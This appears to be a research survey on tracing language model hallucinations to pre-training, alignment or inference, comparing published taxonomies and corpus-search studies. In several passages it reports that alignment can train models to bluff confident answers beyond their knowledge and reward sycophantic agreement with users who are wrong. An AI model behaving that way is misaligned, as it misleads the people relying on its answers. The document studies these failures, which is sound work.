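# Classifying Language Model Hallucinations by Origin: Pre-training, Alignment and Inference

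## What counts as a hallucination, and what it means to give one an origin

A large language model answers a question by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. The answer can be fluent and specific but wrong, and researchers call such errors hallucinations. Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) that the word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. The term now also covers errors in summaries, in answers a model gives from memory, and in the actions of software agents, such as trying to click a button that does not exist.

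Developers build a model in stages, so an error can enter at more than one point. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) names pre-training, post-training and inference as stages where hallucinations arise, and many surveys sort causes in a similar way. Whether we can trace a particular wrong answer to a stage depends on which errors count as hallucinations and what it means for an error to "come from" a stage. Researchers disagree about which errors count, and often don't say what they mean by "come from".

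### How a model is built and run

Pre-training comes first. The developers start with a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random, and with a very large corpus of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one; training then shifts the weights so that the token which really followed gets a higher probability. In the notation that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), training lowers the loss

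$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's approximation to it. The loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to text that actually occurred. Truth does not enter into the formula. A false sentence that occurs often in the corpus gains probability in exactly the way a true one does.

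Pre-training produces a base model. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a completion machine. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same kind. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, which laboratories call post-training and this report calls alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The score may come from a preference model, which is a second network trained on people's rankings of responses, or from an automatic check of the final answer.

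This is a simplified picture. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, lists pre-training, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts before alignment, and then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The order also varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5 applied reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and one version of OLMo 3 went from the base model straight to reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning in between. The developers of these models released checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, after each stage of alignment, so an outsider can trace an error by asking each copy the same question and seeing where the answer changes.

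Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, a decoding rule chooses one, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The rule may always choose the most probable token, but more often it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The probabilities also depend on what the user or developer has put into the prompt, including documents fetched by a search tool.

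### Sorting by symptom

The older of the two common classifications compares an output with the source text given to the model. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Huang and colleagues' survey, a passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in "mountain ranges". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor refutes. In another example from the survey, the summary of a news item about a quantum computing researcher begins with "Dr. Kim from South Korea", though the item doesn't give Dr. Kim's nationality.

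That scheme suits translation and summarising, where there is always a source. Huang and colleagues proposed a different division for assistants that answer from memory. Factuality hallucinations contradict real-world facts or cannot be verified, as when a model says Thomas Edison invented the telephone. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or contradict themselves. For example, a model produces a faithfulness hallucination if it is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead replies that the capital is Paris, even though that answer is true.

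The definitions of these labels vary between papers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, defines "extrinsic" hallucinations as outputs inconsistent with the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues use the term for outputs that contradict the training data or external reality. Rates of extrinsic hallucination from two papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

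None of these labels identifies a cause. Huang and colleagues attribute the Dr. Kim error to pre-training text in which certain names often appear with certain nationalities, although the error is a mismatch between a summary and the article in the prompt, and so looks like a failure of reading at inference. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" each time. This is also an error against the prompt, but they attribute it to a model poorly suited to the task, noting that models receive the word as chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted one D. More generally, Bang and colleagues write that noisy training data and modelling errors can each lead to both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

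One symptom can also have many possible causes. Kalai and colleagues asked the same model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong. The model might have answered 03-07 because a web page gave the wrong date, or because no page gave a date at all. Alignment might have rewarded answering over admitting ignorance, or random sampling might have passed over a better candidate. The answer would look the same in every case. The disagreement between the three answers is evidence against a single memorised falsehood, but seeing it requires repeating the question, because no label on the first answer could show it.

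An automatic score is even weaker evidence. Many benchmarks mark an answer wrong when it doesn't match a reference string, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that the reference list may lack a valid form of the name. A failed match therefore doesn't show that the model hallucinated, or what caused the hallucination if it did.

### Which errors the definitions let in

Suppose a model says that Edison invented the light bulb. He improved on earlier designs, but the claim is common in training data. Huang and colleagues count the answer as a kind of hallucination they call an imitative falsehood. Bang and colleagues would not count it, because they define a hallucination as an output inconsistent with the training data or the input, and they treat an output as consistent with the training data if anything there supports it.

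Bang and colleagues take the stricter view because judging truth requires an authority outside the system, which may be disputed or may change, while judging consistency with what the model had access to does not. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 this is false, but the model has reproduced its data correctly. In another, a supplied document says the 2024 games took place on Mars, and the model, asked what the document says, answers Paris. The games did take place in Paris, but the answer is a hallucination on their definition because it contradicts the document. They also argue that hallucination and factuality should be measured separately, because training a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without giving it any new facts, while retrieval supplies facts.

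This definition has a serious drawback for a classification by origin, because it excludes falsehoods copied from the corpus, the most obvious kind of error that pre-training produces. Bad data can still cause hallucinations when contradictory texts lead to an output that matches none of them. The definition is also hard to apply from outside, since few people can search a commercial model's training data. The benchmark works around this by assuming that Wikipedia is in the data and by using questions about things invented for the test, which cannot be in it.

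Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, whatever the corpus contains. They know of the rival definition but don't need to choose between the two, because their theorem assumes an error-free corpus. Such a corpus cannot support a false statement, so both definitions pick out the same errors. Real corpora do contain errors, so the choice matters outside the theorem. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), narrows the phrase to "confident, plausible falsehoods" and analyses an abstract set of errors without specifying what belongs in it.

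In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model states it without expressing doubt. This excludes "I don't know" and wrong guesses that open with "I am not sure, but maybe". They argue that readers can see the warning in a hedged answer but have no cue to check a confident one. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, 35% defined it as confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work.

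Excluding expressed uncertainty from the hallucination count can remove many errors from it. Kim and colleagues asked two mid-sized open models trivia questions in many wordings, partly to see whether rephrasing would recover the right answer. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 2% of the questions a model had got wrong were classed as expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" when unsure raised this to 32%. However, the study puts a question in this group if no wording produces the right answer and at least one produces an expression of doubt, so a confident false answer to the original wording can still be left out of the hallucination count.

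Liu and colleagues try to unify the rival definitions. They argue that every definition assumes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view (the part of that world available to the model), and a policy for conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under those choices. In their example, a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the prompt is the reference world, but correct if the real world is. This framework is a good way to identify what two papers disagree about, and most of the disputes above are about which reference world to use.

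I think their account is inconsistent about whether the cause of an error matters. Their formal definition depends only on the output, so a bluffed birthday is a hallucination because it is a false claim. In the discussion, however, they treat "incentive or reward errors", where a model may be uncertain but has been trained to sound sure, as a different kind of failure. On that reading, one must know why the model gave the wrong date before one can say whether it hallucinated, and much of what alignment might contribute to hallucination is excluded by definition.

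A broader definition is safer for tracing errors: a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. This includes myths copied from training data and bluffs learned through training, but excludes answers that express uncertainty. The definition does not assume which stage produced the error, so that must be investigated separately.

### Origin as a counterfactual

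The origin of an error is the stage where a change, with the other stages held fixed, would have prevented that error.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, give this idea a mathematical form. They ask how a model's behaviour would differ had the updates of one stage never occurred. Write $\theta_K$ for the final weights, $\theta_K(0_S)$ for the weights that would have resulted from skipping stage $S$ and running all the others, and $\gamma(x,\theta)$ for some measure of behaviour on input $x$. The effect of the stage is

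$$\tau_{K,S} = \gamma(x,\theta_K) - \gamma(x,\theta_K(0_S)).$$

If $\gamma$ is the log-probability of a particular wrong answer, a positive effect means that the stage made that answer more likely. Retraining a model for every question takes a lot of compute, so the method estimates the effect from records of the original training run. The estimates were then checked by retraining with the stage left out. The correlation between estimate and retraining was between 0.86 and 0.98 for the three stages on a task of detecting toxic comments, but fell as low as 0.55 on photographs of faces. The bound on the error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows the stage, so it is loosest for pre-training, the earliest stage. The experiments concern classification, not factual answers, and whether the method works on very large models is open, but the question of how much a stage changed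 an answer's probability also applies to hallucinations.

The test of skipping a stage needs adjusting. Without pre-training, a model couldn't answer fluently at all, so the test would make pre-training the origin of every answer, right or wrong. A more useful test compares pre-training with a specific alternative, such as the same corpus with the Edison claim corrected or a missing birthday added in fifty places. Inference has no updates to skip, so the alternative there is a different decoding setting or prompt. The claim "this error comes from pre-training" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change to pre-training.

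A second restriction is that the change must undo something the stage contributed. Adding a safeguard that the stage lacked does not count. Alignment that taught a model to refuse all questions about inventors would prevent the Edison answer, but nobody would conclude that alignment had caused it. If the base model already gives the answer and alignment leaves it in place, the origin is an earlier stage. If the model would have answered "I don't know" before reinforcement learning and gives a false date after it, reinforcement learning is the origin. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the work of Kalai and colleagues, makes a similar distinction when it says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

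People often confuse a hallucination's origin with the point where it becomes visible. Every hallucination becomes visible at inference, because a model produces text only when it runs, so its appearance there doesn't identify its origin. It can appear long after the training that contributed to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer. In their illustration, a model's reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts this, and still reaches the right answer to the question. The reward then strengthens the whole text, including the false claim. Across six open models, recall of false facts from rewarded reasoning rose by 4.83 percentage points on average over the rest of training, against 0.17 points for false facts the models generated on questions outside the training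 set. This comparison supports a claim about origin because the second group shows how little recall would have risen without the reward. The study measured recall with a multiple-choice test, not how often the false facts would appear in ordinary answers. The model had also generated the false fact before any reward reached it, so reinforcement learning explains the increase in recall but not the first appearance.

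The other common substitute is to ask where the error is easiest to fix. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some misconceptions copied from the web, so a later stage can correct errors introduced by an earlier one. Retrieval can similarly supply missing facts by placing a document in the prompt, which changes what Liu and colleagues call the model's view but not its weights. If wrong birthdays disappear after a developer adds a search tool, the developer learns that the right dates were available somewhere, but not whether the corpus lacked them, the model failed to retain them, or alignment made an answer of "I don't know" less likely.

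## How published classifications sort the causes

Several surveys list causes of hallucination, and these lists are a possible starting point for assigning an error to a stage. Their headings often sound like stages, such as data, training and inference, but the lists were mostly meant to organise remedies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods for reducing hallucination into two groups that match its two groups of causes. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) says that the main reason to look for sources is to find remedies. Such headings show a developer where to intervene, which may not be where the error arose.

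### Causes in single-task systems

Ji and colleagues wrote before chat assistants, about systems that do one job, such as summarising an article or turning a table into a sentence. Developers train such a system on pairs of a source and a reference, which is the output they want for that source. Under "data", Ji and colleagues mainly discuss references that contain more than their sources do. In the WikiBio dataset, for example, the source is the information box of a Wikipedia article and the reference is the article's first sentence, and 62% of those sentences include something the box does not. A model trained on these pairs learns to add details. They call this cause heuristic data collection, because the dataset's makers paired existing texts by a simple rule. They distinguish it from innate divergence, where additions are a normal part of the task, as in small talk.

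Their other heading, "training and inference", covers hallucinations that occur even when the data is good. They cite Parikh and colleagues, who found that models still hallucinated when sources and references hardly diverged. This is close to a real test of origin because it removes the suspected cause and checks whether errors remain.

Four causes come under this heading. The encoder, which processes the source, may learn wrong correlations (imperfect representation learning). The decoder, which generates the output, may attend to the wrong passage, or the decoding rule may add randomness (erroneous decoding). In training the model always continues correct text, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes (exposure bias). The model may also rely on what it memorised in pre-training instead of the source (parametric knowledge bias).

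This scheme is a poor guide to the origin of an assistant's errors. It has no category for alignment, and it groups training and inference together, so it doesn't show which of the two caused an error. The label "data" is also misleading for a modern reader, since it mostly means the pairs for one task rather than the web-scale pre-training corpus. The scheme puts the main effect of that corpus, memorised knowledge that overrides the source, under training and inference.

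### Schemes for general-purpose models

In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) name four sources of hallucination, which they say span the stages of a model's life. (This is not the Zhang group that estimated the effect of skipping a training stage.) One source is missing or false knowledge, which they trace to pre-training. Another is alignment that trains a model to give answers it lacks the knowledge for, or rewards it for agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy). A third is the generation strategy, in which the model produces one token at a time, often by random sampling.

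The remaining source, overestimated capacity, is not tied to a particular stage. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a model's confidence often exceeds its accuracy, and that very large models may be as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. This evidence describes the finished model, and either pre-training or alignment might have made it overconfident. A reader who assigns an error to this source still has to find out which.

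Huang and colleagues sort the causes into data, training and inference, and subdivide each. Data covers misconceptions and biases in the corpus, and knowledge missing from the corpus because the knowledge is specialised or too recent. In one of their examples, a model trained on too little medical text names the wrong gene as the cause of the inherited disease phenylketonuria. Training covers pre-training and the later stages. The four inference causes are randomness in decoding, over-confidence, a limit on what the network's last layer can express, and failures of reasoning.

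Errors that look like a failure to follow instructions can belong under the data heading. In an example from the survey's 2023 version, a sentence listing red apples, watermelon, cherries and strawberries as the most common red fruits appears many times in the training corpus. When a user asks for red fruits other than apples, the model recites the whole list. Judged by its symptom, this is an ignored instruction, but Huang and colleagues attribute it to duplicated text. Their claim could be tested directly by removing the duplicates, retraining the model and checking whether it still includes apples.

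*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sorts causes into data, model and prompt instead of by stage. Its summary table lists 21 factors, 14 of them under "model". These 14 include token-by-token prediction, faults in alignment, random sampling and weak reasoning, so an error classified under "model" could come from pre-training, alignment or inference.

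The prompt heading is more useful, because it separates what the user supplied from what the developer built. If a user's question contains an invented detail and the model elaborates on it, a different prompt would have prevented the error. But Cossio also lists an "overly confirmatory tendency" under this heading, meaning that some models favor a persuasive style over accuracy. A prompt can expose this tendency, but the model already had it before the user typed anything.

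Cossio also reports a theorem that for any computable language model, there is some computable set of correct answers on which the model will err. If so, no change at any stage can rule out all errors on every possible task. But the theorem doesn't help identify which stage caused a particular error, such as a wrong birthday, that better data might well have prevented.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, sort the causes into six stages: data collection and preparation, model architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference. Their scheme is finer than the others. Separating architecture from pre-training makes sense, since developers choose the network's design before they train it, but the boundary is not always clear. For example, they put the training objective under architecture, although it is used during pre-training.

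Evaluation is an odd stage to include. Alansari and Luqman argue that common automatic scores, such as those that count words shared with a reference text, often miss factual errors, so a model can score well and still hallucinate in use. This explains why developers fail to notice errors, but not why the model makes them. Evaluation becomes a possible cause only when developers use the scores to train or select the model.

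The most recent scheme, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), returns to sorting causes into data, training and inference. It lists ten causes and gives each a root, a trigger and a manifestation. For instance, the root may be biased training data, the trigger a culturally sensitive prompt, and the manifestation a culturally skewed answer. This is an improvement for tracing errors because it separates an error's origin from what triggers it.

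Lamba and colleagues don't separate the root from the trigger in every row. For one inference cause, they give the root as extrapolation beyond the training data and the trigger as a query outside the training distribution, which are nearly the same event. In their example, a model states a population for Atlantis. The question about Atlantis is the trigger, but the root is whatever made the model produce a number instead of saying that the city is mythical, which they don't identify in that row.

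### The schemes set against three stages

The table lists each scheme's main causes under the stage where a change would remove them, based on the survey's description of each cause as well as its heading. The last column lists causes that could belong to more than one stage or to none.

| Scheme | Pre-training | Alignment | Inference | No single stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Memorised knowledge that overrides the source; duplicated text | None | Randomness in decoding | Mismatched source and reference; faulty reading of the source; exposure bias (all from training for one task) |
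| Zhang and colleagues | Missing or false knowledge | Problematic alignment | Generation strategy | Overestimated capacity |
| Huang and colleagues | False, biased or missing data; exposure bias | New facts in fine-tuning, listed under both data and training | Randomness in decoding; neglect of the prompt | Limits of the last layer; reasoning failures (both listed under inference) |
| Cossio | Flawed, biased or outdated data | Mismatch with the model's abilities or beliefs (listed under model) | Decoding (listed under model); misleading or unclear prompts | Most other model factors, such as weak reasoning and overconfidence |
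| Alansari and Luqman | Data collection; pre-training | Fine-tuning | Ambiguous prompts; random sampling | Architecture; evaluation; limits of the last layer and of reasoning |
| Lamba and colleagues | Biased, poor or conflicting data | Misaligned fine-tuning | Conflicting prompts; misused context; decoding errors | Memorisation; architecture; extrapolation beyond the data |

The schemes agree most about the obvious cases. All except the one by Ji and colleagues, which covers a different kind of system, attribute copied misinformation or bias to the corpus and allow for the possibility that alignment makes a model worse. Every scheme has an entry in the last column, which shows where it is hardest to use.

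Architecture fits badly into a classification by stage because it is fixed before training begins and affects every later stage. Grouping it with pre-training is a convenience, but it does no harm if acknowledged as one, since changing a finished model's architecture requires training it again.

### The same cause under different headings

Fine-tuning a model on answers containing facts it did not learn in pre-training may make it more prone to hallucinate. Huang and colleagues list this cause twice, under data as a fault in the examples and under training as a fault in supervised fine-tuning. Both descriptions are right, because every training stage uses data. Classifying errors by the stage that produced them removes the duplication, since choosing different examples and changing how the model learns from them are both changes to alignment. A developer who reads only the label "data" might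 look for the fault in the web corpus rather than in alignment.

Snowballing, in which a model makes an early mistake and then produces further errors that fit with it, is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues put it under pre-training, as do Alansari and Luqman, who explain that in training the model only continues correct text and so gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues put it under generation strategy, and Lamba and colleagues list it as a manifestation of decoding errors. *Cognitive Mirage*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, divides causes into data collection, knowledge gap and optimisation process, and puts snowballing under optimisation process with exposure bias and random sampling.

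The surveys describe different steps in the same causal sequence. Suppose a biography opens by calling a lawyer a doctor and goes on to describe her patients. Sampling a different word instead of "doctor" might have prevented the whole passage, which makes the later errors an effect of inference. Training the model to correct itself might have prevented the description of patients, but not the word "doctor". That first error needs its own explanation, which could be a gap in the corpus. A classification should therefore list the opening error and the later ones separately, because a single entry called "snowballing" doesn't explain how the opening error arose.

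The reversal curse is the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail when someone asks the question the other way round. Huang and colleagues discussed it under data in the 2023 version of their survey, as a failure to recall knowledge, but moved it to inference in the journal version, as a failure of reasoning. The two passages are almost word for word the same and rely on the same evidence. They may have moved it because the failure appears when the model answers, but it concerns how the model learned the fact. Under a counterfactual definition, it belongs to pre-training unless a change of prompt or decoding would have prevented it.

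Surveys disagree in the same way about hallucinations that arise because the corpus lacks a fact. Huang and colleagues attribute them to a limit of the data, and Zhang and colleagues trace them to pre-training. Lamba and colleagues classify confident answers about something outside the training data under inference. All three classifications could apply to the same invented population figure. As with the false birthday, the choice between pre-training and alignment depends on whether the model would have declined to answer before some later stage of training.

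Published classifications also place under inference some causes that no inference setting can change. One is the softmax bottleneck, a limit on the network's last layer that may prevent a model from giving high probability to several very different next words at once. Huang and colleagues list it under inference, and so do Alansari and Luqman, even though their classification has a separate stage for architecture. Lowering the temperature reshapes the probabilities that come out of the last layer but doesn't change which patterns the layer can express.

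The surveys list decoding as a cause of hallucination but differ on which settings are responsible. Huang and colleagues say that a higher temperature raises the risk. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, did better than random sampling on several benchmarks. Lamba and colleagues instead blame greedy decoding and low temperature.

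Some arithmetic shows how both could be right. At temperature $T$, the model draws a token with probability

$$p_T(t) = \frac{p(t)^{1/T}}{\sum_{t'} p(t')^{1/T}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the token's original probability. Suppose the model gives a wrong occupation probability 0.6, the right one 0.3 and a third one 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of the first occupation from 60% to about 78%, and cuts the chance of the right one from 30% to about 20%. If the right occupation had started with 0.6, the same change would have helped it by just as much. Low temperature favours whatever the model already ranks first. When that is a falsehood, the temperature makes the error more frequent, but training produced the ranking. An entry that says only "decoding" can't tell a developer which way to turn the setting, or whether the setting is the main problem.

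Two labels, "exposure bias" and "over-confidence", also change meaning between schemes. In most of these surveys, exposure bias is the gap between training, where a model continues correct text, and use, where it continues its own. Brunello describes a 2023 scheme by Wang and colleagues in which it means a tendency to produce whatever resembles most of the training text, such as gender stereotypes. The two problems would need quite different remedies. Huang and colleagues use "over-confidence" for a model that attends too much to the words it has just written and neglects the source, whereas Cossio uses it for a model that is too sure of wrong answers. Two people could therefore give an error this label and disagree about its cause.

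### How the surveys arrived at their categories

The categories come from reading other papers rather than from tracing a sample of errors to their causes. Zhang and colleagues say they chose papers for novel insights, strong experimental results or reliable evaluation methods, and favoured recent work. This method suits a survey but can't show how common each cause is. Although two thirds of Cossio's factors concern the model, the model may not cause two thirds of hallucinations. Researchers may have written more about the model or split it into more factors.

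Lamba and colleagues describe their method in the most detail. They searched four academic databases for work published between 2020 and 2025 and found 157 articles. Screening titles and abstracts left 112. They then removed 7 duplicates, 5 articles because of their language and 58 whose full text they could not get, and kept 30 of the remaining 42. Losing those 58 is a serious weakness, because they made up more than half of the articles that passed the first screening and were removed for a reason unrelated to their quality. The review also relies on the final 30 to cover the detection, mitigation and prevention of hallucination, as well as its causes. Its summary table lists ten causes and cites one paper for each, which Lamba and colleagues describe as a representative example.

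Lamba and colleagues also give rules for coding each paper. For example, a paper counts as being about causes if it explains what produces hallucination, and about detection if it finds hallucinations after they occur. A paper can have several codes. The rules are meant to let other researchers reach broadly the same result, but Lamba and colleagues report no test of this in their account of the method. More importantly for questions of origin, the rules sort papers by topic and don't cover how to assign a cause to data, training or inference. Lamba and colleagues offer only a general description of each of these headings, allow them to overlap, and acknowledge that classifying studies across several stages takes interpretive judgment.

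Allowing overlap is reasonable, since biased data and an unlucky decoding choice can combine to cause one error. But if an error can be counted under two headings, the shares can add up to more than 100%, and a rise in "inference errors" may only mean that annotators have started marking inference as a second cause.

Agreement between surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks. Surveys draw on one another, so six that name the same cause may rest on one original experiment. Alansari and Luqman cite Huang and colleagues when they explain how alignment can lead a model to answer beyond its knowledge, and they repeat the example of Edison and the light bulb. Cossio reuses the Nile summary. Zhang and colleagues and Cossio both use an example in which a model starts by discussing the basketball commissioner Adam Silver and drifts to his predecessor, Stern. Zhang and colleagues classify it as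 a contradiction of the earlier text, while Cossio classifies it as a nonsensical response.

Surveys can state a claim more strongly as they repeat it. Ji and colleagues report that Dziri and colleagues found a positive correlation between hallucination and a decoding rule that increases variety. Ji's group suggests the added randomness as an explanation, but calls this a conjecture. Brunello, also citing Dziri and colleagues, states that increasing variety raises the chance of false or unfaithful text. This may well be true, but anyone deciding whether decoding produced a particular error needs to know whether the evidence shows an effect or only a correlation.

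### What to check before adopting a scheme

The word "data" is the easiest to misread. It can mean the pre-training corpus, the fine-tuning examples, the documents in a prompt, or all of these, so a reader should check which is meant. Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use it as a heading, but for largely different material. The date and version of a survey matter too, as the reversal curse shows. Two teams that label errors with different versions of Huang and colleagues' scheme can't safely compare their totals.

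The scheme should also cover the system in question. Many assistants now answer from documents fetched by a search tool, and an error may start with a false or badly chosen document. The scheme by Wang and colleagues has a separate group for retrieval errors, including cases where the model is distracted from the question by the retrieved text or misinterprets it. In most of the other schemes, these errors have to go under a general heading for prompts or context.

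There is a similar problem with reinforcement learning, which the surveys by Huang et al., Zhang et al., and Alansari and Luqman all describe as training on human preferences. They discuss sycophancy and human approval but not rewards from automatic checks, so they leave out a cause that Atmakuru and Goyal found in that setting, where models memorised their own false statements.

When an expensive decision, such as whether to retrain a model, depends on the cause of its errors, it is worth following the survey's citation to the original experiment to check whether anyone changed the suspected stage and saw the errors change. Parikh and colleagues' result provides this evidence, at least for the kind of system they studied. A plausible account of how a flaw might lead to errors doesn't provide it, even if many surveys repeat the account.

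Two people can test whether a scheme is usable by independently classifying the same thirty or so errors and comparing their answers. Disagreements will usually arise because the scheme has no rule for a cause that fits two headings. Recording the stage and the ingredient separately prevents many of them. "Alignment; training examples; the base model could not answer this question" is longer than "data", but another person can check it and see what to change to test whether it is right.

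## Checking the training data for false, missing and rare facts

People who blame pre-training for an error usually mean that the corpus contained the falsehood, lacked the right answer, or mentioned it too rarely for the model to learn it. Anyone with access to the corpus can check these explanations by searching it. If a model says that Edison invented the telephone, a search might find pages that agree, pages that credit Alexander Graham Bell, both, or neither. The result rules out some explanations, but it doesn't show that any particular page produced the answer.

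### Tracing hallucinations to open corpora

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of hallucinations in several kinds of task. They first collected errors with a benchmark of 10,923 prompts in nine domains: Python packages, scientific references, summaries, simplified texts, biographies, meetings between historical figures, requests for more list items than exist, yes-or-no questions and counting questions. Fourteen models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 7B, produced about 150,000 responses. Software split each response into claims and checked them against a suitable reference, such as the official index of Python packages. Error rates depended heavily on the domain. GPT-4 invented 4% of the packages it used, but answered 86% of yes-or-no questions falsely.

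The researchers then searched pre-training corpora for some of the false claims and sorted them into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the corpus.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the corpus, or a fact that the model took out of context.
- Type C: neither was in the corpus.

They describe Type A as incorrect recollection, Type B as incorrect knowledge in the data and Type C as fabrication. These are claims about causes, but the search only shows what the corpus contains.

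This is why one error can be both Type A and Type B. In their example, a corpus may include news articles that correctly say Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya. If a model answers "Kenya", the search will find both kinds of source. To learn whether the conspiracy websites caused the answer, we would have to know what the model would have said if it had been trained without them.

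Ravichander and colleagues traced errors in five settings and used a different test in each.

| Setting | What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages | The invented name anywhere in the corpus | 38% to 72% of the names, depending on the model |
| Senators' education | The correct college, or a document supporting the wrong one | The correct college was commonly present |
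| Historical meetings | Both people's dates, or both names in one document | The two names rarely appeared together |
| Summaries | A misreading of the article, or an outside addition | 83% misreadings, 17% additions |
| Simplified texts | The invented term anywhere in the corpus | 65% of the terms |

Most of the matching documents were not false, so the package result is weaker evidence of bad data than it looks. Some names belonged to files in people's own projects, and others to functions in larger packages or programs in other languages. Some of the "invented" names may not be errors. For example, programmers correctly import rest_framework after installing a package that the index lists under a different name. Others, such as my_class, are placeholders that probably occur in any large collection of code.

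The samples were also small, and only OLMo's developers had published their training data. Of OLMo's 73 invented names, 28 appeared in that data. The highest share, 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B, comes from searching C4, a public collection of web pages used in place of Llama's undisclosed training data.

The senator test gives clearer evidence that missing data is unlikely to explain most of the Llama models' errors. The prompts asked whether any senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, and the right answer was always no. A model that answered yes had to name a senator, and C4 commonly contained that senator's real college. The corpus may instead have mentioned the college too rarely, alignment may have favoured a definite answer, or the model may have produced "yes" first and then a name to fit it.

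For historical meetings, the researchers chose pairs of people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The two names in a pair rarely appeared in the same document, so the corpus gave little basis for claiming they had met. But an error counted as Type A in this test if the corpus gave both people's dates, from which a reader could work out that they never met. In the senator test, the corpus had to state the correct fact outright, so the shares for different settings are hard to compare.

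Most errors in summaries came from the model misreading the article in the prompt and had little to do with missing or false documents. OLMo 7B was an exception, with 46% of another 50 errors adding something from outside the article. Ravichander and colleagues searched ten related documents for each fact they could trace, but found no source for any of these additions. The training data could still be responsible, because if an addition comes from a learned association, as may have happened with Dr. Kim's nationality, searching for a statement about that person would not reveal it.

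### Repeated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on the training distribution, and contains 817 questions written to elicit such answers. The paper contrasts these falsehoods with errors that come from learning the data badly, such as when GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that learned its data better should make fewer such errors but repeat more myths.

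In 2021, the best model tested on TruthfulQA, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you can't see anything in it, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

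Lin and colleagues inferred imitation from the models' behaviour rather than from a search of the corpus. They had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so they might have selected for some other weakness. However, a second family of models, which they had not used for selection, showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference. These checks make odd phrasing an unlikely cause, though Lin and colleagues accept that subtler weaknesses related to meaning remain possible.

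The trend has since reversed. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the same researchers, reported that the most capable models often scored highest, and that the best one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Scores improved with size even among base models, but base models did substantially worse than assistants of similar general ability. This suggests that alignment suppresses many of the myths that models learn in pre-training. Finding a myth in the training data is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will repeat it.

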